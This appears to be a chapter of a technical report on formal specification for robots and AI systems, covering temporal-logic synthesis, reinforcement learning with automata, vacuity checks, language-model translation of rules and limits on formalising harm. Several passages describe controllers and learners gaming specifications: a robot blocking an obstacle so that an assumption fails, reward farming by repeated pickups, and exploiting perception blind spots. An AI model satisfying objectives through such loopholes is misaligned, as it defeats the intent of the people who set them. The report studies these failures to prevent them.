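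For a moving robot, engineers can also split the problem into two layers. *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bahari Kordabad, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot in two rooms joined by a sliding door. The environment keeps requesting one of three targets, and the door opens or closes when the robot enters certain targets. Solving a game on a small graph shows which moves the robot must avoid and which it may make only finitely often. The game treats moves between regions as instantaneous, so each situation in the game becomes a task for the physical robot, such as "reach target 1 and stay there, avoiding the wall and target 2". A lower-level controller carries out the task despite bounded disturbances and changes course when the request changes.

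### Winning by breaking the assumption

When no strategy exists, the engineer can revise the formula or give the robot new abilities. Tumova and colleagues also suggest adding assumptions about the environment, though these create a loophole.

Suppose the cart delivers to a shelf at the closed end of an aisle, where a worker picks goods. If the worker never leaves, the cart can never deliver, so the engineer writes

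GF clear → GF deliver

where *clear* means that nobody is in the aisle. The engineer expects the cart to wait until the worker leaves. But the cart can also park across the open end while the worker is inside. The aisle is then never clear, the assumption is false and the formula is true, although the cart delivers nothing. Step 3 of the algorithm looks for exactly such strategies.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, found that standard tools regularly produce strategies that satisfy a specification by preventing its assumptions about the environment from holding. In their example, a robot and a moving obstacle share a maze of three columns and two rows, and both have to pass through the middle column. The robot must keep visiting two opposite corners, on the assumption that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. The synthesis tool slugs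 returned a strategy in which the robot waits for the obstacle to leave its lower corner, then drives into that corner and stays there forever, so the obstacle can no longer visit it. If the obstacle is slow to start, the robot parks in the middle instead.

Majumdar and colleagues' repair is to require a non-conflicting strategy, which never takes away the environment's chance to meet its assumptions. After any finite sequence of moves, some continuation must still satisfy them. This condition resembles "the cart can still dock from every reachable state", which LTL can't express, so the engineer can't simply add it to the formula. Majumdar and colleagues build it into the algorithm instead. The number of set operations needed still grows with N² in the worst case, but their experiments took longer:

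| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard: states | Standard: time | Non-conflicting: states | Non-conflicting: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | under 1 s | 46 | under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | under 1 s | 1,401 | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

In this table, every strategy from the standard algorithm blocks the obstacle. These strategies are small because blocking takes little planning, so a surprisingly small controller may be a warning sign. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible, the standard strategy for the 3 × 20 maze grew from 64 to 3,926 states.

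A non-conflicting strategy leaves the environment some way to meet its assumptions, but perhaps only one. If the model omits the obstacle's need to return to its charger first, the robot may leave open only a route that the obstacle can't use. In the warehouse, the cart might leave a gap wide enough for a worker but too narrow for one with a trolley.

Other approaches change the condition for winning. In obliging games, the controller must meet its guarantees whether or not the assumptions hold, and must also leave the environment able to meet the assumptions, which makes these games harder to win. Cooperative synthesis first looks for a controller that enforces both the assumptions and the guarantees, and relaxes this goal if none exists. Assume-admissible synthesis assumes that the environment pursues its own goals sensibly.

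An engineer can also repair the formula by hand, changing the assumption to GF(clear ∨ blocked), where *blocked* means the cart is obstructing the exit. Parking there forever then makes the assumption true, so the cart still has to deliver. But the engineer must think of every way the cart could interfere, such as giving the worker an endless series of parcels to unpack.

Safety rules have a similar loophole. Under a plain implication, a controller may break its rules immediately if it can later force the environment to violate an assumption. Bloem and colleagues close this loophole with a stricter reading, in which the controller must follow its rules for as long as the environment has satisfied the assumptions.

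### Training with an automaton

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its policy to increase the total. It doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. Most methods for LTL turn the formula into an automaton and derive the rewards from it (Shao, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, 2025).

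Suppose the cart must keep collecting parcels and returning to its dock without ever coming within 2 m of anyone:

GF pickup ∧ GF docked ∧ G ¬breach

**1. Translating the formula into an automaton.** Three states are enough here. FETCH changes to RETURN when the cart picks up a parcel, and RETURN changes back to FETCH when the cart docks. A breach leads to FAILED, which the automaton never leaves. The change from RETURN to FETCH is accepting, so a trace satisfies the formula if this change happens infinitely often. This automaton is deterministic. For other formulas, researchers often use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which restrict where nondeterministic choices can occur but can still be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

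**2. The automaton runs alongside the environment.** After each action, the software reads the atomic propositions and updates the automaton. The policy receives both the cart's state and the automaton's state, because the cart's position alone doesn't determine which way to turn at a junction. The cart should turn towards the shelves in FETCH and towards the dock in RETURN.

**3. Reward accepting transitions.** The cart receives 1 whenever the automaton changes from RETURN to FETCH, and 0 otherwise.

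The fourth step is to train the policy with an ordinary learning algorithm. The automaton keeps running with the policy when the cart goes into service, because the policy uses it as memory.

More reward doesn't always mean a higher probability of satisfying the formula. To keep the total finite, learning algorithms usually discount later rewards, so that a reward after t seconds counts for γᵗ, with γ just below 1. Suppose the cart can choose between two routes:

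- The short route takes 10 seconds per trip and carries a 1 per cent risk of a breach.
- The long route takes 100 seconds and carries no risk.

A cart that always takes the short route eventually commits a breach, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0, while one that takes the long route satisfies it with probability 1. But for γ = 0.99, the short route earns about 8.6 in total and the long route about 0.6, so the learning algorithm chooses the short one. The long route earns more only if γ is above roughly 0.9999. If the risk of a breach were smaller, γ would have to be even closer to 1, and the engineer usually doesn't know the risk. Shao considers existing guarantees of optimality impractical partly for this reason, since nobody knows how to choose the settings they depend on, and partly because the algorithms need too much data.

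Cameron Voloshin and colleagues proposed discounting by the number of accepting transitions instead of by time. In the example, the long route then has the higher return for every γ. But this method can still favour a controller that is less likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose one cart has a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck at the start and no risk afterwards, and another has a 0.1 per cent risk of a breach on every trip. With γ = 0.9 per delivery, their expected returns are 8.1 and 8.9, although the first satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.

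### Reward machines

Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. A reward machine is an automaton whose transitions produce numerical rewards, and an engineer can draw one without writing a formula. For the cart, the engineer could use the same three states and give a reward of 0.1 for the change from FETCH to RETURN and 1 for the change back. The intermediate reward helps early in training, when the cart rarely completes a whole trip.

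The machine's memory also prevents the common mistake of rewarding a step each time it is repeated. If every pickup earned 0.1, the cart could collect more reward by putting down the same parcel and picking it up again. The machine rewards a pickup only in FETCH, so the cart has to dock before another pickup earns a reward.

Learning algorithms can use the engineer's knowledge of the machine. When the cart drives from the aisle to the dock in FETCH, the program can calculate what reward the same movement would have earned in RETURN, because the machine's state doesn't affect how the cart moves. Each real step therefore provides a training example for every state of the machine.

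### A predictor in place of the automaton

A large automaton takes a lot of computation to build, and some tasks have no finite automaton. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) replaces the automaton with a neural network that predicts, from the trajectory so far, whether the policy will satisfy the specification. A second network chooses actions based on the current state and the predictor's internal features. Training still requires a program to check finished trajectories, because the predictor learns from the program's verdicts.

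Brozovich and colleagues prove that the features contain as much information as the automaton's state if any two automaton states give clearly different chances of success and the predictor estimates these chances accurately. The first condition can easily fail. An untrained cart almost never completes a trip, so its chance of success is close to 0 in both FETCH and RETURN.

The experiments tested the new method on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to keep visiting a blue and a purple landmark, go to a yellow one after any visit to an orange one, and avoid a red one and a second robot. The baseline methods received the automaton's state and extra rewards for progress, while the new method received neither.

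| Method | Average reward over five training runs |
|---|---|
| Actor-Predictor | 0.091 ± 0.003 |
| CyclER | 0.072 ± 0.022 |
| LCER | 0.057 ± 0.033 |

Actor-Predictor scored highest but learned most slowly. The scores count rounds completed in 135-second episodes, so they don't measure the probability of satisfying the formula forever.

In a grid world, the agent had to do errand *a* some number of times and then errand *b* the same number of times. No finite automaton can check this for every number, because it would have to count without limit. The automaton that Brozovich and colleagues built for CyclER counted only to 15 and still had 137 states. Four of the five Actor-Predictor training runs reached nine repetitions of each errand, and the fifth got stuck at one. CyclER reached two, well below its cap, so the cap doesn't explain its lower score.

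The gain also depended on Actor-Predictor's exponential reward weighting, which strongly favours the rare best trajectories. Without this weighting, the method got stuck at one repetition, as an ordinary learning algorithm did. The experiment therefore shows that combining the predictor with this weighting works, but not how much the predictor contributes.

Training can also reward partial compliance, an approach Elkoussy and Perez used with a small language model. None of these methods shows that the trained policy satisfies its specification, so an engineer who needs a guarantee still has to verify the policy or attach a monitor or shield.

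### Why learning guarantees fail

Ideally, a learning algorithm would come with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The engineer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. It must do so within a number of steps that the engineer can calculate in advance from ε, δ and the sizes of the environment and the formula.

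Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved in 2022 that no algorithm can give this guarantee for an LTL formula unless whether the formula holds is always settled within some fixed number of steps. "The cart docks within ten minutes" meets this condition, but "the cart eventually docks" doesn't.

Two warehouses show why. In both, the cart has to enter one of two corridors and can't turn back:

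- Corridor A leads to the dock half the time and to a dead end otherwise.
- Corridor B ends at a closed door with the dock behind it. In warehouse 1, the door never opens. In warehouse 2, it opens with a probability of one in 100 million at each step.

For F docked, corridor A succeeds with probability 0.5 in warehouse 1 and corridor B with probability 0. In warehouse 2, corridor B succeeds with probability 1, because the cart can wait as long as it takes. If the algorithm practises for a million steps, the chance that it ever sees the door open is at most 1 per cent, so it almost always gets the same data in both warehouses and can't tell them apart. If it returns a policy that enters corridor B with probability x, that policy falls short of the best one by 0.5x in warehouse 1 and by 0.5(1 − x) in warehouse 2, and at least one of these is 0.25 or more.

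A longer practice period doesn't help, because for any number of steps fixed in advance, there is a warehouse whose door opens even more rarely. Adding a deadline of 600 steps does, because the door in warehouse 2 opens within that time with a probability of at most 0.000006, so corridor A is the right choice in both warehouses. Without a deadline, the difficulty comes partly from the formula itself. At one step per second, the cart in warehouse 2 waits about three years on average, and docking after that wait satisfies F docked just as well as docking today.

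Rare events cause the same problem for safety. If each step carries a one in 100 million risk of a breach, G ¬breach eventually fails with probability 1, but if the risk is exactly 0, it holds with probability 1. Rajeev Alur, Suguman Bansal and colleagues proved in 2021 that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for safety specifications in general. They also showed that some ways of converting LTL formulas into rewards can't preserve the best policies if the transition probabilities are unknown. Choosing γ for the cart's two routes is difficult for the same reason.

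These results rule out a bound on the number of steps that holds for every environment. They don't rule out algorithms that find the best policy eventually, although nobody can say in advance when to stop them. Researchers have also obtained bounds by adding assumptions:

- **Known structure.** In 2014, Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu assumed that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The engineer would then know whether the door can open.
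- **A minimum probability.** In 2022, Voloshin and colleagues assumed a known lower limit on the probability of every possible transition. If this limit is 1 in 1,000, about 4,600 steps at the closed door are enough to conclude with 99 per cent confidence that it never opens.
- **A limit on waiting.** Mateo Perez, Fabio Somenzi and Ashutosh Trivedi gave an algorithm in 2024 whose bound depends on how quickly a good policy makes progress towards satisfying the formula.

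Engineers can instead change the meaning of the formula. In 2023, Alur and others studied discounted LTL, in which satisfaction counts for less the later it comes. If all the operators use the same discount factor, a reward machine can express the formula and ordinary learning algorithms can optimise it. Discounting removes the sensitivity to rare transitions, but a high discounted value no longer means a high probability of satisfying the original formula.

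Whether an added assumption is reasonable depends on the system. A manufacturer may know the smallest failure rate that matters for a motor, but a lower limit on the probability of anything a person might do is much harder to justify.

### What rewards and formulas can express

David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward function, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They also gave polynomial-time algorithms that take a task in a known environment and either construct a suitable Markov reward function or report that none exists.

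A cart on a ring of aisles with two junctions may drive clockwise or anticlockwise, but must never change direction. In LTL, this is G clockwise ∨ G ¬clockwise. If a Markov reward function gives both permitted policies the highest possible total, then both directions are optimal at each junction. A cart that drives clockwise from junction 1 and anticlockwise from junction 2 therefore also earns the highest total, although it goes back and forth along the same aisle. A reward machine solves this by recording the first direction and penalising any change.

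LTL has a different limit, because a formula is either true or false of a trajectory and so can't rank three outcomes by itself. Suppose the cart should deliver as many parcels as possible, and its three routes deliver 0, 1 and 2 parcels. A reward of 1 per parcel ranks the routes correctly, but any LTL formula gives at least two of them the same value. An engineer could count true as 1 and false as 0 and add the values of "at least one parcel" and "at least two parcels", but that sum is a reward function.

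Reward machines with discounting can't express everything that LTL can. Suppose the cart enters the dock with probability x at each step. It satisfies F docked with probability 1 if x > 0 and with probability 0 if x = 0. The expected discounted reward changes smoothly with x, so it can't have one value at x = 0 and a different, constant value for every x > 0. The jump at 0 also makes F docked impossible to learn with a PAC guarantee.

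In 2024, Rohan Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives. They showed that reward machines, LTL and long-run average rewards can each express some task that the other two can't, and argued that no formalism is both much more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current techniques.

Some requirements can't be expressed in LTL or as Markov rewards. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2023 that Markov rewards can't express most "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, the agent must always be able to return to its starting point. LTL can't express this requirement, just as it can't express AG EF docked. If the engineer has a model, a program can find the states from which a return is possible and label them with a new atomic proposition, *can_return*. The requirement then becomes the safety property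 G can_return. A shield can enforce this property, and a reward function can penalise the cart for violating it.

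## Writing specifications that say what was meant

Proof, monitoring, synthesis and training all take the formula as given, so any mistake in it carries over to the result. A precise formula can be wrong in several ways:

- Its atomic propositions may not match the world. If *close* stays false while someone stands in front of the warehouse cart, R2 puts no limit on the cart's speed.
- Its structure may not match the intention. An author who writes close → F slow and forgets the G in front has a rule that applies only if someone is close at the very first step.
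- It may leave something out. R1, R2 and R3 all hold if the cart drops its parcels in the aisle and then docks.

### Propositions computed by neural networks

The proposition *close* compares one measured number with 3.5 m, but many useful propositions cannot be defined this way. Nobody can list the conditions on camera pixels under which an image shows a person, so engineers train a neural network on labelled images and use its output as the proposition. Dalrymple and colleagues allow these neural predicates in specifications because training can capture concepts that are hard to define by hand.

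A proof that uses a neural predicate is about the network's output. Let *seen* be true when the network reports a person within 3.5 m. A proof of G(seen → F_[0,2] slow) does not rule out trajectories in which the network misses someone and the cart drives past at full speed, because these satisfy the formula when *seen* is false.

The engineer also needs a limit on the network's errors to draw a conclusion about real people. Let δ be the highest probability that a trip violates the formula, and η the highest probability that the network misses a nearby person at some point on the trip. If the cart fails to slow for a real person, either the network missed that person or the trip violated the formula, so the probability of a failure is at most δ + η. If the network misses one person in 1,000 and each trip has 100 independent encounters, even a proof that the formula always holds (δ = 0) guarantees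 only that about 90 per cent of trips will be free of failures.

As with model error, tests may underestimate η, because an algorithm that rewards the cart for satisfying the formula also rewards it for approaching people from angles at which the network misses them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, in which a proxy that tracks a concept under normal conditions can stop tracking it once a system optimises the proxy. If the monitor uses the same network as the controller, both miss the same person and the monitor reports nothing.

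Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry argued in 2022 that engineers should start by specifying the whole system rather than its perception component. A specification for perception alone would have to define which images contain a person. R1 avoids this because it concerns the distance between the cart and a person's body, which a simulator can compute exactly. The perception network's errors then matter only if they lead to a breach of R1. Missing a person for a fraction of a second is harmless at 30 m but may not be at 3 m. However, the world model must generate the images that the cameras would record in each state, so the guarantee depends on how realistic those images are.

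### How well people read formulas

Even with perfect propositions, an author can combine them wrongly and a reviewer can fail to notice. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, ran the first study of how people misunderstand LTL. Over two years, they gave learners and researchers three written surveys and also asked participants to think aloud while they worked. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and decided whether a given trace satisfies a formula. Judging a trace involves no translation, so mistakes there point to a misunderstanding of the logic itself. The study found several misconceptions that matter for teaching, tools and the design of new languages.

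In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can validate a specification by reading it. The 62 participants, only some of whom knew formal methods, read sets of STL constraints for an agent in a grid-based game of capture the flag. They judged whether the constraints would keep the agent out of harm and still let it complete its task. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

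Participants also tended to call specifications valid, which made them more accurate on valid specifications and less accurate on invalid ones. This bias is dangerous because reviews are meant to catch invalid specifications. One game with a mixed group of participants can't show how well a professional team would do with good tools. But Siu and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop assuming that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret, and should test better displays and training before claiming that they are.

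### Vacuous passes

A program can find some mistakes more easily than a reader can. Suppose an engineer defines *close* as "the distance reading is under 3.5" and *breach* as "the reading is under 2", but the sensor reports centimetres rather than metres. The readings in the cart's log are 600, 400, 300, 250, 400 and 500. *Close* is never true, so R2 holds however fast the cart drives. R1 holds as long as the cart stays at least 2 cm away from people.

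R2 passes vacuously here because the part of the formula about slowing down does not affect the result. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM published a way to detect vacuous passes in 1997. Their method replaces one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy, and checks the new formula. If it also passes, the replaced part did not affect the original result.

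Replacing *slow* with "false" in G(close → F slow) gives G(close → F false). F false never holds, so this is equivalent to G ¬close. The mislabelled log satisfies G ¬close, so the tool gives a warning. The correctly labelled log violates it at t=2, so the original pass was not vacuous. When the stronger formula fails on a model, the counterexample is a trajectory in which the cart comes close to someone, and the engineer can use it to see how the rule applies.

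The tool can give a warning when nothing is wrong, for example when a cart satisfies R2 vacuously because there are no people in its warehouse. It can also miss a faulty formula. To check R1, which is G ¬breach, the tool replaces *breach* with "true". The result, G false, fails on every trace, so the tool gives no warning, even though the confusion of units has made R1 almost worthless.

Contradictory assumptions cause the most extreme vacuous passes, because no trajectory satisfies them, so every guarantee that depends on them holds. A satisfiability check can reveal such contradictions, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes checking a set of STL requirements efficiently as an important open problem. Even a consistent assumption can lead to a vacuous pass if the controller can make it false, as the cart did in the previous section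 by blocking an aisle.

### Example traces and specification patterns

R2 requires only one slow reading within two seconds, although the warehouse may have wanted the cart to stay slow until the person is no longer close. The two rules have different formulas:

- A: G(close → F_[0,2] slow)
- B: G(close → F_[0,2] (slow U ¬close))

Instead of asking the warehouse manager to read them, an engineer can show a trajectory on which they disagree:

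| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| slow | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The cart speeds up and slows down every second beside the same person. Formula A accepts this trajectory, because a slow reading always follows within two seconds. Formula B rejects it, because by t=2 the cart should have begun a slow stretch that lasts until the person is no longer close. The manager only has to decide whether this behaviour is acceptable. A program can find such trajectories by translating both formulas into automata and searching for a trace that one accepts and the other rejects.

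Authors can also avoid writing formulas from scratch. Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett observed that the same few kinds of requirement keep recurring, and in 1999 they published a catalogue of specification patterns. The patterns include absence (p never happens) and response (p always leads to q). The formula G(close → F slow) is an example of response. Each pattern can be given a scope, such as the whole trace, the part after some event, or the part between two events.

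The scopes make authors face decisions they might otherwise overlook. Suppose the cart's door must stay shut from pickup to docking. With the scope "between pickup and docking", the formula is

G((pickup ∧ ¬docked ∧ F docked) → (¬open U docked))

With "after pickup until docking", it is

G((pickup ∧ ¬docked) → ((¬open U docked) ∨ G ¬open))

The two formulas differ if the cart breaks down in the aisle and never docks. The first then requires nothing, so the door may be open while the cart holds controlled drugs. The second still requires the door to stay shut.

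### Translation by language models

Language models can now translate ordinary sentences into formulas. Schön and colleagues measured how often these formulas are equivalent to reference formulas. They ran two leading commercial models once each on three sets of instructions, with rules and examples in the prompt. They also built a small translator that runs on a robot's own computer and fills in formulas by answering multiple-choice questions.

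| Translator | Robot instructions (%) | Nested formulas (%) | Mine-rover commands (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Small local translator | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |

The commercial models did best on the mine-rover commands, which combine up to three requirements from a fixed list of pattern families. These models got about a quarter of the nested formulas wrong. On the robot instructions, the local translator used a catalogue of eight patterns that could express 674 of the 678 reference formulas, and it always produced valid LTL formulas. It still got a fifth of the instructions wrong, mostly because it chose the wrong options when the catalogue contained the right ones.

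Error rates can be much higher. In *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was given twenty examples and still got 48 per cent of its STL and LTL translations wrong. A small model that other researchers had trained for the task got only about 2 per cent wrong. Part of the gap is probably due to the benchmark's conventions, which a model can learn from its training data but can't always infer from the sentence being translated. The benchmark also gives conflicting reference formulas for 114 instructions, so no translator can match all of them.

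A valid formula can still contain the mistakes that Wang and colleagues warn about, such as wrong propositions, operators, time intervals or groupings. Asking the model to translate the same sentence several times catches some of them. When five STL translations of a sentence disagreed, 78 per cent were wrong. But 37.5 per cent were wrong even when the translations agreed, so agreement is weak evidence of correctness.

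Wang and colleagues address this by letting the system reject doubtful formulas. The system translates each formula back into English, has a language model score how well the result matches the original sentence, and combines that score with a measure of how well repeated translations agree. It accepts only formulas whose combined score is above a threshold, which the researchers set using examples with known answers. The method limits the expected share of instructions that lead to an accepted but wrong formula, as long as new instructions resemble those examples.

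With a limit of 10 per cent, the system accepted about 35 per cent of the STL instructions and declined all the LTL ones, on which GPT-5.2 made more mistakes. The limit applies to accepted formulas that are wrong, as a share of all instructions, including those declined, so up to 29 per cent of the accepted STL formulas could still be wrong. An engineer who wants a low error rate among the accepted formulas would therefore need to ask for that figure separately.

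### Ambiguous sentences

Some apparent translation errors come from ambiguous sentences. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) examined four datasets used to compare translators and removed 18 sentence-formula pairs (5.7 per cent) because the formula was wrong, was trivially true or false, or changed its meaning on finite traces. In one dataset, 76 per cent of the test pairs also appeared in the training data.

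Many sentences had more than one reasonable meaning. "First go to bay A, then go to bay B and stay there" might forbid the cart to pass through bay B on its way to bay A, or it might not. Two of the datasets consistently chose the permissive reading, although Saha and colleagues argue that someone who writes "first" usually means the strict one. They made a second version of these datasets without the sentences on which the two readings differ:

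| Dataset and version | One language model (%) | NeuroSTAR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConfoNL, original labels | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| ConfoNL, unambiguous | 93.4 | 96.4 |
| SynthNL, original labels | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| SynthNL, unambiguous | 97.4 | 100.0 |

NeuroSTAR, Saha and colleagues' own translator, uses two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each at two settings, to write four candidate formulas. It then turns the candidates into automata and finds short traces on which they disagree, as with formulas A and B. A language model judges which traces fit the sentence, and the candidates are revised until they converge. In these tests, NeuroSTAR's lead over a single model was at most 3 percentage points, while removing the ambiguous sentences raised the single model's accuracy by 7 and 21 points. Asking the writer what a sentence means may therefore help more than a better translator.

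Schön and colleagues took their robot instructions from the same research project as ConfoNL. Some of the errors in the first column of their results may also be disagreements about ambiguous sentences.

### Traffic law as a test

Saha and colleagues also tried NeuroSTAR on Virginia's traffic code. Earlier researchers had identified 114 of its 207 numbered sections as relevant to self-driving cars and translated six of them by hand, which left 108. These sections average 273 words, while ConfoNL sentences average nine. The four initial candidates were equivalent for 87 per cent of the ConfoNL sentences but only 25 per cent of the laws.

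The researchers had no correct formulas to compare against, so they tested one consequence of each translation. They took the shortest trace that violated the formula, and two of them judged whether it also broke the law, with a third settling disagreements. NeuroSTAR converged on a formula for 107 laws, but one formula was trivially true, so no trace could violate it. For 89 of the other 106 (84 per cent), the trace broke the law. A formula can pass this test and still permit behaviour that the law forbids, so the 84 per cent figure does not measure accuracy.

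The paper's main example shows how. The law requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle and stay there until it has passed. In shortened notation, NeuroSTAR's formula is

G((siren ∧ ¬officer) → F(pulled_over ∧ ((pulled_over U passed) ∨ G pulled_over)))

*Siren* means that an emergency vehicle is approaching with its lights and siren on. *Officer* means that a police officer is directing traffic. *Pulled_over* means that the car has stopped at the edge of the road, away from any junction. *Passed* is true whenever *siren* is false or *officer* is true.

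A driver who ignores an ambulance and parks at the edge of the road an hour later satisfies the formula, because *pulled_over* and *passed* are both true at that moment. The shortest violating trace can't reveal this problem, because it has a single step, in which an emergency vehicle is approaching and the car hasn't pulled over. A deadline would help, but the law's only time limit is "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", so someone would have to choose a number of seconds.

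Saha and colleagues found that missing propositions were the main remaining limitation. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had read the laws and listed 352 propositions for the formulas to use. The law on aggressive driving covers several offences, such as speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings, but the list had only one proposition for all of them, so the translation became G ¬aggressive_driving. This formula is correct but incomplete, because it leaves the content of the law to whatever program decides when *aggressive_driving* is true. The translations often lost distances, speeds and named places in the same way.

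Most translation tests miss this problem because they supply the propositions. VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that William English and colleagues published in 2025, also tests whether a system can connect the words of an instruction to the right propositions in a particular environment.

### Learning formulas from examples

An engineer can also provide trajectories instead of sentences. A person marks some as good and others as bad, and a program searches for the shortest formula that is true of the good ones and false of the bad ones. It needs both kinds, because the formula "true" fits any set of good examples. Even with both, the examples may not determine which formula was meant. Minimum distances of 2 m and 2.5 m both fit the cart's log, and only an example in which the cart's closest approach to a person was between 2 m and 2.5 m could distinguish them.

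Recorded examples may also contain sensor errors. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, allow for this by considering every trace that differs from the recorded one in at most k truth values. Their program searches for a short formula that fits at least one of these traces for each example, but it may leave a limited share of the examples unfitted. They tested it by generating traces from a known formula, corrupting them and comparing the learned formula with the original.

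In one test, the original formula was G((hot ∧ occupied) → X cooling), which requires the air conditioning to be on one step after a room is hot and occupied. In three of four runs, the program learned G(cooling → occupied). Fahim and colleagues acknowledge that this reverses the implication and omits the temperature condition, but they still consider it closer to the original than most of the formulas that earlier methods produced. However, a controller built from it could leave the air conditioning off forever, because the learned formula is true whenever the air conditioning is off.

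In another test, the original formula was G ¬p, but the program learned ¬p. For the cart, this error would turn "never come within 2 m of anyone" into "don't start within 2 m of anyone". Fahim and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. Engineers can start from learned formulas, but these formulas need the same vacuity checks and example traces as any other draft.

### Levels of specification

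All these methods help an author express a requirement that someone has thought of. None of them would add "don't drop the parcels" to a list that lacks it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank eight approaches to specification by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A group of people judges whether the system is safe |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
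| 3 | Hand-written formulas for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Logical formulas with neural predicates for human concepts |
| 5 | Formulas assembled from parts that AI systems write and people audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety, which take great effort |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in every context |

The cart's three requirements are at level 3, and so are most of the rules for tool-calling agents described earlier. Xiao and colleagues used a level 2 specification when they had a second language model judge each tool call. A rule that relies on a network to detect nearby people is at level 4.

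The ranking assumes success, so a higher level is not always better in practice. Level 5, for example, depends on people noticing mistakes in AI-written formulas. Siu and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers who simply read the formulas would miss many of them, and a long list of plausible parts could worsen the bias towards approval.

### Can anyone formalise harm?

Level 3 is enough when the danger is a collision. For a general-purpose assistant, the natural requirement is that it never gives harmful advice, and Dalrymple and colleagues explain why this is hard to formalise. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the recipient and their surroundings, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The requirement could instead forbid advice that the assistant believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a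 neural network. Harm is also vague, since people disagree about borderline cases. The definitions of Richens, Beckers and their colleagues make the concept precise, but only once someone supplies a causal model, utilities and a default.

In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued more broadly against relying on formal verification for AI safety. He argued that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model well enough for strong guarantees.

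Dalrymple and colleagues' answers to the objection about modelling came up in the discussion of uncertain models. They have several replies to the difficulty of specifying harm:

- **Narrower tasks.** A system with one job often allows a concrete definition. A specification for automated medical research could limit how dangerous the molecules it identifies may be, and one for a self-driving car could combine traffic law with a ban on physical injury.
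- **Several specifications.** Developers can require a system to satisfy many candidate definitions, or a probability distribution over them, so that a mistake in one matters less.
- **Hypothetical judgement.** A specification could define harm as whatever a group of wise people would judge to be harmful.
- **Learning from data.** A program could infer from people's choices what they value, in the form of a reward function.

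The last two replies raise the same problem in another form. A definition based on wise people's judgement requires a model of how they would judge, which is probably another neural predicate. Learning from data has the same difficulty as learning formulas from examples. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, are compatible with more than one reward function.

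The reply about narrower tasks is stronger, because a specification can be useful without defining harm exactly. It only has to exclude all harmful behaviour of a given kind, even if it also excludes much that is harmless. R1 works this way, since coming within 2 m of someone is usually harmless, but a cart that never does so can't run anyone over. A similar rule for advice would have to exclude every answer that might hurt someone in some situation, including most useful medical or legal advice. How far the approach extends therefore depends on how many serious dangers can be excluded by a conservative rule that still leaves the system useful.

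Software has many such boundaries. For example, engineers can define exactly which parts of a computer's memory a program may read or write. ARIA cites work by the American defence research agency DARPA with seL4, a formally verified operating-system core. Components like it withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real machines, including a manned helicopter. This success supports ARIA's decision to begin with cybersecurity, but it is little evidence that anyone can specify harm in a conversation.

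Testing also faces the problem of vagueness, because people who test an assistant have to decide which answers are harmful. But they can decide case by case and change their minds, while a proof needs a definition that covers every case in advance. This favours human judgement where cases are varied and mistakes are reversible. Where a single mistake could be catastrophic, a narrow formula that covers only that mistake may be more useful than a broad judgement that comes too late to prevent it.

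As AI systems take over the search for proofs, ARIA expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. The programme is therefore interested in tools that help people express requirements they know only tacitly, and tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also wants ways for the people affected to deliberate about acceptable risks, since setting the 0.001 in a bound on collisions means choosing who bears how much danger. One way to test such tools, based on Siu and colleagues' experiment, is to give reviewers specifications with known faults and count how many they still approve.
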